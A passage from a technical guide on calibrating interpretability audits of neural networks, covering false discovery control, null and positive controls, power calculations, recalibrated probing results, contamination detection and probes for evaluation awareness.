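Rateike and colleagues measured how many false statements the selected set contained but gave no p-value for the maximum score. At layers 20 and 24 of OPT's 32, their more precise variant returned sets in which 45% and 69% of the sentences were false, compared with 10% in the test data. In BERT, the share was close to 10%. The method could therefore find false statements in OPT, but because the search always returns a set, its output would look much the same if there were none. An auditor could calibrate the method by scanning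 many batches of true sentences and recording the highest score in each.

*Knockoffs* control the false discovery rate in a different way, by giving every feature its own artificial control. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to find out which features of a sparse autoencoder carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method builds a copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no further connection to the labels. A regression then uses originals and copies together, and each feature gets a score $W_j$, the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of false positives among the large positive ones. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

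$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With a target of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

The guarantee requires copies that behave like the originals, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero. Sparse features are zero most of the time by design, and one of the top three was active on only 5.2% of inputs. The 10% is therefore a target, and nobody has shown that the method meets it here. The result also doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features carry no signal, since a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is small. The analysis uses labelled sentences as its units, so it can identify features inside one model but can't show that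 the model differs from others.

When a screen has control companies or models, the auditor can calibrate any of these combined scores more simply. She computes a sum, a scan score or a longest run for the candidate and each control, then ranks the candidate's score among the controls' scores. Gröger and colleagues prove that their permutation p-value stays valid for any summary of the whole grid, and the same reasoning applies to rows of control scores. The auditor has to choose the summary beforehand. If she takes the better of the maximum and the sum for the candidate, she has to do the same for each control.

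### Choices nobody counted

The auditor may have searched more than the 640 cells in front of her, by trying three token positions, two ways of building the directions and two ways of normalising activations. That would make 12 versions of the analysis and 7,680 tests, and a threshold of z above 3 would flag about 200 of them by chance. If she reports only the version that worked, a reader will correct for 640 tests at most.

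Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for *circuits*, the subsets of a network's connections that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. The behaviour was GPT-2 small's ability to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, using only options found in published software, and summarised each circuit in a standard statement of which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how large the circuit is.

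Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited early layers (41% of the total), and the next most common credited late layers (28%).

Holding constant the most influential choice, the measure used to evaluate circuits, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The rate for random circuits of equal size was higher, at 38.2%, so the method does better than random selection. The study covers one small model and one task, and the figures could differ for other models and tasks.

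Repeating the analysis with new random seeds, a common robustness check, would have missed almost all of this disagreement, because fixing the seed lowered it only from 73.2% to 73.1%.

The maximum statistic can correct for analytic choices as easily as for layers. If every control goes through all 12 versions of the analysis, 19 controls are still enough for a p-value of 0.05. But the auditor has to record every version she tries, including those she abandons after a glance at the scores, because the controls must go through the same search.

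### Fixing one layer in advance

With only five controls, the auditor has too little data to search across concepts, layers and versions of the analysis, so her best option is to name one of each before scoring. The t-test's p-value of 0.026 for the candidate company then needs no correction. If 0.026 were instead the best result from 640 cells, it would not be evidence of an anomaly, because she should expect about 17 cells at least that extreme by chance.

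She needs to choose the layer for a reason that doesn't involve these six companies. For example, she could train a few copies of a model to favour a fictional company and use the layer where the favouritism is easiest to detect. She could also average the standardised scores over a fixed block of layers, say 12 to 20. This gives each company one number and is less likely to miss an effect that peaks a few layers away from her guess. To keep the t-test exact, she should calculate the scaling for each layer from other companies.

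Splitting the prompts doesn't solve this problem. If she chooses the best cell using half the prompts about each company and tests it on the other half, she guards against noise between prompts but not against differences between companies. A candidate that happens to score high on "competence" at layer 14 for a harmless reason will score high there in both halves. Replacing the controls for the second stage doesn't help either, because the candidate's harmless high score still determined which cell she tested.

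A layer fixed in advance may be the wrong one, and a null result there gives little information about the other 31. The auditor can still publish the full grid of 640 scores, labelled as exploratory, and use it to choose the cell for a later test on a different model or a new set of companies. With 19 or more controls, she can choose between testing a single fixed cell and using the maximum statistic. The fixed cell needs a smaller effect to reach significance, but the maximum statistic can detect an effect in a cell she wouldn't have known to pick.

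## Testing the calibration and its power

Before trusting a screen's result, researchers should run the finished screen once on data with nothing to find and once on data with a planted signal. SeqMaestro, a tool for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, attaches both runs to every result (*SeqMaestro*, 2026). It shuffles the labels for the first run and simulates labels from five known features for the second. If the screen misses those features, finding nothing in the real data is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

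### Running the screen where there is nothing to find

The null run has to include every step of the real analysis. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives an example using an audit that looks for features of test questions associated with a language model's errors. Shuffling the errors among the questions removes any real association, so any finding the audit then reports is false. Over 50,000 such runs, the audit with 100 decoy features as controls reported at least one finding in 22.6% of runs, and in 8.4% of runs a finding also survived a check on held-out questions. With 1,000 decoys, the rates were 9.8% and 3.7%.

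An auditor with a large set of controls can split it at random, call one half "suspect" and run the screen on the two halves. Braun recommends doing this twenty times and testing whether the p-values are uniform, meaning that 5% fall below 0.05, 50% below 0.5, and so on. Because the split is random, the two halves are exchangeable whatever they contain. The check can therefore expose errors in the code or the statistics, but it can't show that the controls were a fair comparison for the real candidate.

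A null run can miss errors in any step it leaves out. Braun's own method subtracts a baseline estimated from a random split of the reference texts, and the permutation test treated that baseline as fixed. The method had passed its simulations, but on real models the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much between splits as the null distribution. Allowing for this variation changed the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

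Null runs can also show that a screen is too cautious. Braun tested four pairings of a model and a text source where almost nothing should have been detectable, and got p-values between 0.94 and 1.00. Braun counts this as a pass because there were no false positives, but uniform p-values would rarely all fall so close to 1. Even if we treat the two models as one test per text source, leaving only two tests, both p-values would be 0.94 or higher only about once in 280 tries. The correction may have been removing too much, which would make real effects harder to detect.

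The null run should also account for hardware. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's pattern of co-active features moves with further training. Recomputing the pattern for the same model on another type of GPU moved it about as far as retraining with a new random seed did. In an earlier version of the study, one training method seemed to have a larger effect the longer it ran. The trend disappeared when they computed everything on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim.

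### Five controls in the candidate's place

With five companies, the auditor can let each control take the candidate's place and score it against the other four.

| Control treated as the candidate | z against the other four | One-sided p (t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 (either one) | −0.6 | 0.68 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.04 |

The company that scored 1.3 gets almost the same z-score as the real candidate and is flagged at the 5% threshold, although the auditor chose it as an example of normal treatment. This doesn't prove the test is faulty, because even a perfectly calibrated test has a 25% chance of flagging one of the five controls if scores are normally distributed. It can't flag two, because two high scores mask each other. The observed false positive rate can therefore only be 0% or 20%, whatever the true rate is.

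The exercise is even less informative for the rank test. Five different scores always produce the ranks one to five, so the p-values look uniform by construction.

Rotation is still worth the few minutes it takes because it catches gross errors. For example, if the auditor had built her direction by contrasting the candidate's prompts with everyone else's, and she repeated that step for each control, every control would rank first when it took the candidate's place.

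### How many clean runs are enough

Independent runs, each with a new normal candidate and new controls, are more informative, but five is still very few. A screen with a 20% false positive rate would flag none of five normal candidates about a third of the time. Two or more flags in five runs would be a warning, since that would happen only 2.3% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below a given limit, the auditor needs this many independent runs:

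| False positives seen | Runs needed for a 5% limit | Runs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The first row uses the exact bound from "Bootstrap intervals from few controls". The rule of three gives nearly the same figures, 60 and 300. For a screen with five controls, 59 independent runs would require 354 companies.

A screen with a true flag rate of exactly 5% would produce no flags in 59 runs only about one time in twenty. The auditor therefore has to either set a stricter threshold than the limit she wants to prove or prove a looser limit. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true 5% rate is below 10%, she needs about 180 runs.

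Testing the p-values for uniformity doesn't solve this problem. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the uniform one. To reject uniformity at the 5% level, the gap has to exceed 0.56 with five runs and 0.29 with twenty. If the auditor mistakenly used the normal curve with five controls, her nominal 5% threshold would flag 10.4% of normal cases. But the true distribution of p-values would differ from the uniform one by at most 0.055, so twenty runs would almost certainly miss the error. Counting flags at the threshold she will use is more sensitive, but it still takes about 150 runs to detect the doubled rate with 80% probability.

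Large simulations can also mislead, because a 5% rate measured over 2,000 runs has a standard error of half a percentage point. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a test of language models' confidence rejected 7.25% of true nulls in one setting. An exact test, which is valid by construction, rejected 6.60% on the same data, so most of the excess over 5% was due to chance. Running a known valid test on the same null data is an easy safeguard.

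Few auditors will find 354 companies, but they can simulate thousands of six-company screens to check the arithmetic under an assumed null, and rotate the real controls to catch leaks. Neither check measures the false positive rate on real companies, and auditors have to say so in the write-up. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, sets a good example. It acknowledges that its rule for making claims has no demonstrated false positive rate in general, because its controls don't come from any defined population.

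### Running the screen where there is something to find

A screen that never flags anything, such as the rank test with five controls and a 5% threshold, passes every null run. A screen can also lose power and still pass. Braun's method depends on a variable the analyst picks to capture surface differences between texts, and in simulations a poor choice cut power from 83% to 45% while the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

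Reblitz-Richardson deals with this by building a *positive-control ladder*, a single scale that shows a floor, the matched null, the measurement, and the scores of cases known to have the property. The measurement was how much of a direction lies inside the three-dimensional "moral subspace" described in "Choosing the controls". To score these known cases, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn, rebuilt the subspace from the others, and measured how much of the omitted direction lay inside it.

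At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, where the model computes whether to refuse, the known positives (directions built from moral texts) scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score at this token is therefore not evidence that a refusal direction is unrelated to morality.

The null was high because the activations at that token effectively use only about 14.7 dimensions. A random direction in a space that small has about 3/14.7 of its squared length inside any three-dimensional subspace, so its typical score is $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$, which is within the range of the known positives. A few huge dimensions saturate other nulls, but here the largest dimension held only 0.2% of the variance. Standardising the dimensions barely helped and left the null at 0.52. Measuring at the tokens of the request itself solved the problem, because the known positives did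 stand out there.

A narrow space is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a position is unusable. GPT-OSS-20B had a similarly narrow space at the corresponding token, yet its known positives scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. The auditor should measure the known positives directly instead of ruling out a position because its space has few dimensions. For her own ladder, she could fine-tune copies of the model to favour one of the control companies weakly, moderately and strongly, then score that company in each copy and note where the screen begins to flag it.

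*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds a known signal to the data at six strengths, from zero to four. The p-value was 0.197 at strength 0.5 and 0.016 at strength 1. Strength 1 was about 7.7 times the signal the measurements carried on their own, so the study's negative result does not rule out weaker signals.

Planted effects are often easier to find than natural ones. Adding a multiple of the "favourable judgement" direction to the activations tests only whether the screen computes its score correctly, because the screen measures that same direction. Planting the effect by fine-tuning is a better test, though the results may not carry over to other models. When *CleanScore* planted leaked test questions in small models, the size of the effect varied fourfold between models.

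A natural positive control is even better, if one exists. Chen and colleagues' measurement clearly detected supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, but it couldn't distinguish light reinforcement learning from differences between reruns. They rightly call the second result a non-detection rather than an absence of change, because the reinforcement learning had improved the model's accuracy on its task.

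Passing both kinds of run doesn't establish what a flag means. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test for labelling the features of sparse autoencoders rejected all 16 meaningless features. Removing a feature that it accepted had the predicted effect on the model in 45% of cases, against 0.5% for matched controls. The labels therefore carried information, but more than half of them had no support from the removal test.

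### Working out the power in advance

For the t-test with one candidate, power has an exact formula. Suppose favouritism raises a company's score by $\delta$ standard deviations above what it would otherwise have been. If scores are normal,

$$\text{power} = P\left(T_{n-1}(\lambda) > t_{0.95,\,n-1}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

where $T_{n-1}(\lambda)$ follows a noncentral t distribution, the distribution of the t-statistic when there is a real effect, and $t_{0.95,\,n-1}$ is the one-sided 5% cutoff. The *singcar vignette*, a guide to software for comparing one patient with a control group, uses this formula. In its example, a patient two standard deviations below the mean of 16 controls has a 58% chance of being flagged.

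| Controls | Shift detected with 80% power | Power for a shift of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 standard deviations | 45% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 55% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 59% |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 64% |

Adding controls soon stops helping, because it improves the estimate of the null distribution but doesn't make the distribution narrower. The candidate's own score still varies as much as any normal company's. With an estimated standard deviation of 0.2, a test with five controls can detect a shift of 0.67. That figure is rough, because with only five controls the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57, and the detectable shift from 0.4 to 1.9. Estimating the standard deviation from earlier screens would be better.

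Neuropsychologists plan studies around this ceiling. Mitchell, McIntosh and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, planned to compare each patient with 24 healthy people at a one-sided 2.5% level. By the formula, a deficit must be about 3.0 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. They warn that subtle deficits may go undetected in individuals, so they also test whether more patients are flagged than expected by chance. An auditor could run the same test on several suspect models, although results that share controls aren't independent.

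Their plan replaces any control whose robust z-score is beyond 2.5, because outliers reduce power. Copying this step in a screen would be risky, because part of the power gained would come from extra false positives.

### More controls, more prompts or fewer tests

The variance of a company's score is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_p^2/m$, where the first term is real variation between companies and the second is the noise left after averaging over $m$ prompts. With 50 prompts per company and a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, noise contributes 0.005 of the total variance of 0.04. The table compares ways to use extra effort, with a Bonferroni correction where there are 20 tests.

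| Design | Shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 controls, 50 prompts each, one test | 0.67 |
| 5 controls, 500 prompts each, one test | 0.63 |
| 10 controls, 50 prompts each, one test | 0.57 |
| 20 controls, 50 prompts each, one test | 0.53 |
| 5 controls, 50 prompts each, 20 tests | 1.55 |
| 20 controls, 50 prompts each, 20 tests | 0.84 |

Cutting the number of tests is the first priority because it requires no more controls or prompts and, with five controls, matters far more than anything else in the table. The next priority is adding controls, up to about 20. Going from five controls to ten helps more than using ten times as many prompts, and with 19 the auditor can drop the assumption of normality, since a rank test then detects a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations. Adding prompts is better than adding controls only when there are very few prompts. With five prompts per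 company, the detectable shift would be 0.97, and going to 50 would lower it to 0.67.

A power calculation that uses the wrong unit will make a study seem more sensitive than it is. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), which studies a deepfake detector, reports a smallest detectable difference of 0.9 AUROC points if the units are videos, but 1.5 points if they are training runs, with three runs per method.

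For an effect averaged over many independent cases, more data can make up for more tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) gives the number of cases needed as

$$N = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\left(z_{\text{power}} + z_{1-\alpha/2k}\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of tests, $\mu$ the effect, $\sigma$ the noise and $\tau$ an allowance for heavy tails. Going from one test to 640 multiplies the data needed by only about 2.9. A single candidate offers no such trade. Even with unlimited controls, 640 tests raise the detectable shift from 2.5 to 4.6 standard deviations.

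Sometimes a larger experiment won't help. Before rerunning a Llama experiment with erratic results on a larger scale, Reblitz-Richardson used saved scores to calculate the power of the proposed rerun. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests, which left little room for an increase, and no feasible number of extra cases would have given a clear answer. The calculation took an afternoon and no GPU time, which is a good reason to save the score for every prompt and not just the averages.

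### A reporting template

A reader should be able to recompute the result from the report. The template below is filled in for the company example, assuming the auditor fixed her list and test in advance and hasn't yet run a positive control.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model favours the candidate over comparable companies (one-sided) |
| Control unit and number | Company; 5 |
| How the controls were chosen | The six largest companies by revenue in one industry, from a named ranking, minus the candidate; fixed before scoring |
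| Number of tests | 1 (one concept, one layer, one version of the analysis) |
| Null | Normal scores, mean and standard deviation estimated from the controls (t, 4 degrees of freedom) |
| Raw scores | Candidate 1.6; controls 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 |
| z-score, as a description only | 3.0 |
| Leave-one-out range | z from 2.6 to 5.4; p from 0.009 to 0.052 |
| Exact p | 0.026 by the t-test; 1/6 (0.167) by rank, without assuming normality |
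| Null run | Each control in the candidate's place: 1 of 5 flagged at 5%; false positive rate on real companies not established |
| Positive control | None yet |
| Shift detectable with 80% power | About 0.67, if the standard deviation is 0.2 |
| Conclusion | The candidate scored highest of six. This is weak evidence of favouritism, and it passes the 5% threshold only if normal scores follow a bell curve |

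The z-score is labelled as descriptive because a large value can't make up for a lack of controls. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved their model 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between four reruns. But with four reruns, exchangeability alone can't justify a p-value below 1/5, so they based their claim on the size of the effect, a comparison with another training method and a replication on a second model.

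## Published probing claims after recalibration

Most probing papers compare a probe's accuracy with chance. This is a weak baseline, because a probe can beat chance by picking up individual words, the format of the prompt or the source of the text. Several studies have repeated common probing experiments against stricter nulls and found weaker support for many of the original claims.

### Control tasks and selectivity

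Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Probes could identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

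| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was not meaningfully better at the real task, and it could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned the real ones. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore arise because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

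Selectivity estimates how much of the accuracy the probe could have reached by memorising, and this works only if the random tags are a fair comparison. It is not a significance test. Control accuracy is averaged over thousands of words, so a new set of random tags would give nearly the same figure, and even a gap of 4.5 points would get the smallest possible p-value.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for real tagging. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a related problem when its prompt-based probe got 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The activations identify each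 word, so they already contain what a probe needs to learn random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so that the effort of memorising counts against it.

Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for instance in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. This description omits that Hewitt and Liang assign the random tags to words that recur in the test set, so a probe can do well there by memorising them. If every input gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new inputs, however flexible it is.

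In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe with an attention mechanism predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations with 88% accuracy. A linear probe reached 32%, and the attention probe reached 28%, close to chance, when trained on random labels. The paper concludes that the attention probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself. The random-label control makes a leak between training and test data unlikely, so the 88% figure is probably valid. But the control doesn't rule out that the probe computes the answer, because a probe powerful enough to do that would also have failed after training on random labels.

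### Trained networks against random ones

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity because they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, tests for similar false positives in neural networks. For each of three claims, the team probed 100 randomly initialised networks exactly as they probed the trained one, then ranked the trained network's score against the random networks' scores.

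The first claim was that BERT represents whether a film review is positive. The team averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences, trained a linear probe at every layer, and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. The probes were far more accurate than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were the results distinguishable from those for the random networks. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and words such as "awful" are enough to predict the sentiment of many reviews. BERT's advantage over the random networks was larger at the later layers, so a larger experiment might distinguish them.

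For parts of speech, the team used 500 sentences from a standard news dataset and trained one probe per layer. Accuracy still peaked in the middle layers, as originally reported. But only those layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. Méloux and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information. The test measures what training the layers has added, and much of the information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and remains after they pass through random layers.

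The third claim comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's work on whether language models contain a map of the world. The team trained probes to predict places' latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

| Comparison | z | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings against guessing | about 100 | Whether the embeddings contain geography |
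| Late trained layers against late random layers | about 25 | Whether trained layers leave more readable geography than random ones |

The figures of 100 and 25 come from different tests and use different standard deviations, so the drop doesn't mean that three quarters of the original effect was spurious. The geography claim passes both tests, but the second is easier to pass than it sounds. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and only about 38% after passing through random layers. A trained layer could therefore do better than the random ones just by preserving what was already in the embeddings. Late layers would have to explain more than 45% to show that training adds geographical knowledge beyond the embeddings.

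With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is too high for any of BERT's 12 layers to pass a Bonferroni correction. Using the maximum statistic across layers would avoid this problem.

Comparison with a random network can also invalidate a claim entirely. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, to see whether it had learned chemical properties such as drug-likeness. The probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.016 between random seeds. Probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained network. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had taught it something, but these probes couldn't detect it.

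### Did the model see the test questions?

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, because the model may then have memorised the answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, claimed that a probe can detect whether a model has seen a text in training. They took texts the model had never seen, chose half at random, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half. They trained a linear probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves, then applied it to the original model to detect which other texts that model had seen during training.

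On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.698 with Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative. On ArxivMIA, a benchmark of scientific abstracts built for the same paper, it had an AUROC of 0.603 with OpenLLaMA-13B, compared with 0.559 for the best alternative.

Both benchmarks take their "seen" texts from before a cutoff date and their "unseen" texts from after it, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun trained a classifier that separated WikiMIA's two groups with 85.5% accuracy without running any of the target model's layers. Braun concludes that no score on such a benchmark can count as evidence of memorisation.

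That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't prove that the probe detected dates. Liu and colleagues trained it on random halves, so its training labels contained no information about dates. Dates could still have affected the result, because the direction the probe learned may respond to recent topics, and because the team chose the layer and learning rate on validation data with the same date split. They also tried nine prompt wordings on ArxivMIA with another model, TinyLLaMA. The AUROC ranged from 0.543 to 0.592, and the headline figure for that model matches the highest of the nine.

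A better test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Liu and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.540 for questions this model had seen once and 0.519 for those it had seen twice. Braun considers these the most trustworthy figures in the paper because the seen and unseen questions were a random split of the same benchmarks.

The figures give some reason to doubt that. Liu and colleagues describe sampling seen questions from the training data and unseen ones from the standard dataset, but they don't describe a random split. With 800 questions in each test group, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.014 under the null, so the probe's 0.540 is 2.8 standard errors above chance. But on the same questions, a rival method based on text compression scored 0.461, 2.7 standard errors below chance. Memorisation should raise that score, so either the low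 score was a chance result among the 14 they reported, or the two groups differ in some other way that could have helped the probe.

### Braun's protocol

Braun's own protocol compares a set of suspect questions with a reference set twice as large:

1. The analyst finds reference questions that the model hasn't seen and that nobody could tell from the suspect ones by reading them. Most benchmarks have no such set.
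2. She records activations at the end of each question, before the answer. A probe that could read the answer might detect that the model gets the suspect questions right, which is the effect she is trying to explain.
3. At each layer $\ell$, she fits a probe to tell suspect from reference questions and records its accuracy $A_\ell$ on held-out questions.
4. She splits the reference set into two groups whose texts differ about as much as the suspect and reference texts do, and fits the same probes to tell them apart. The model has seen neither group, so these accuracies, $B_\ell$, show what text differences alone can produce.
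5. She subtracts one profile from the other and combines the layers with weights that add up to zero:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B_\ell), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

6. She shuffles the labels, refits the probes with the shortcut from "Rank and permutation tests", and ranks the real $T$ among the shuffled ones.

Braun adopted several of these steps after simpler versions failed in simulations without any contamination. The obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, taken at the best layer. In the simulations, its false positive rate depended almost entirely on how many surface features the analyst included. (The paper calls these features the "control set", but their number has nothing to do with the number of controls.)

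| Surface features | Accuracy of the surface classifier | False positives, best layer's excess | False positives, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% | 2.5% |

The intended rate was 5%. The two sets of texts differed by the same amount in every row, but a classifier with more surface features learned the difference less well from the same number of questions. The analyst then subtracted too little, and the remainder looked like contamination. Adding more surface features as a precaution would have made the error worse. Layer weights that sum to zero remove the problem, because a constant $c$ subtracted at every layer contributes $c\sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$.

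The contrast tests whether the probe's accuracy changes with depth in a way that suggests memory. But differences in the text can also become easier to read in deeper layers. When they became 50% easier to read, the contrast without a baseline had a false positive rate of 72%, and subtracting $B_\ell$ brought it back to 5%. In a second simulator, text differences became harder to read with depth, and the contrast without a baseline couldn't detect contamination.

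The baseline also needs as many questions as the main comparison, because a probe's accuracy depends on how much data it is trained on. With half as many, the false positive rate was 21.7%, compared with 6.7% when the sizes matched. In the second simulator, the baseline's size made no difference. Step 6 refits the probe because resampling questions with the probe held fixed sometimes gave too many false positives (see "Rank and permutation tests").

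### When the baseline is itself an estimate

Braun then applied the protocol to a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data contained a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The rest of the same test file served as the reference set. A classifier using surface features was right only 51% of the time, which confirms that the texts were well matched.

| Times the model saw each question | Text given to the probe | p, baseline treated as exact | p, baseline's variance included |
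|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result looked significant and would have survived a Bonferroni correction for four tests. But it came from the questions the model had seen less often, and the statistic had the opposite sign for the same questions without the rest of the record. The contrast also wasn't significant without subtracting the baseline.

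The last column adds the variation described in "Testing the calibration and its power", where, over eight random splits of the reference set, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null.

If the baseline's error is independent of the rest, the variances add. Let $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviation of the null with the baseline held fixed, and $r$ the baseline's standard deviation as a multiple of $\sigma_0$. The true standard deviation of $T$ is then

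$$\sigma = \sigma_0\sqrt{1 + r^2}$$

For normal scores, ignoring the baseline's error has this effect:

| $r$ | True rate of a 5% test | True rate of a 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 5.0% |
| 1.3 | 16% | 7.8% |
| 1.56 | 19% | 10% |

The t-test for one new case includes this correction. Its baseline is the mean of $n$ controls, so $r = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and the factor is $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$. A more elaborate baseline can be much noisier than a mean, and many analyses subtract such a baseline without estimating its error.

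The formula roughly reproduces Braun's correction. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a z-score of 2.43. With $r = 1.31$, the standard deviation is 1.65 times as large, so the z-score falls to 1.48 and the p-value rises to 0.070. Braun got 0.0745 by adding random noise of the right size to each shuffled result.

Both numbers are imprecise because eight splits give only a rough estimate of $r$. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from eight normal values runs from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate, so the corrected p-value could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.20. Braun also warns that the baseline and the main comparison share reference questions, so their errors may not be independent. The result is best described as unresolved. Averaging the baseline over many splits would remove some of the noise, but not the part that comes from having only one set of reference questions.

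The problem did not appear in Braun's simulations because they were too favourable. The analyst builds the baseline by splitting the reference set along some surface feature of the text. In the simulations, that feature closely tracked what made the questions differ, but with real text the analyst has to guess which feature to use. When Braun made the simulated feature less accurate, the baseline's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

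The simulations were also small, with 40 to 60 runs per setting. In one setting the full protocol had a false positive rate of 8.3%, which would be five flags in 60 runs and is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Judging by the simulations, the method would usually detect a difference of one or two accuracy points between the embeddings and the best layer. But with a baseline as noisy as the real one, the difference would have to be 1.6 to 1.9 times as large to be detected as often, so failing to find contamination in PIQA doesn't show that the model has no trace of it.

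### Probes that detect something else

A probe can outperform both random-network and shuffled-label controls and still track a property other than the one it is named after. For example, researchers usually train probes for *evaluation awareness* (a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it) to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. The questions and prompts also differ in format, since many benchmark questions are multiple-choice.

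In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched the two groups for length, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on prompts that separate purpose from format. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
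|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting chat prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formal language.

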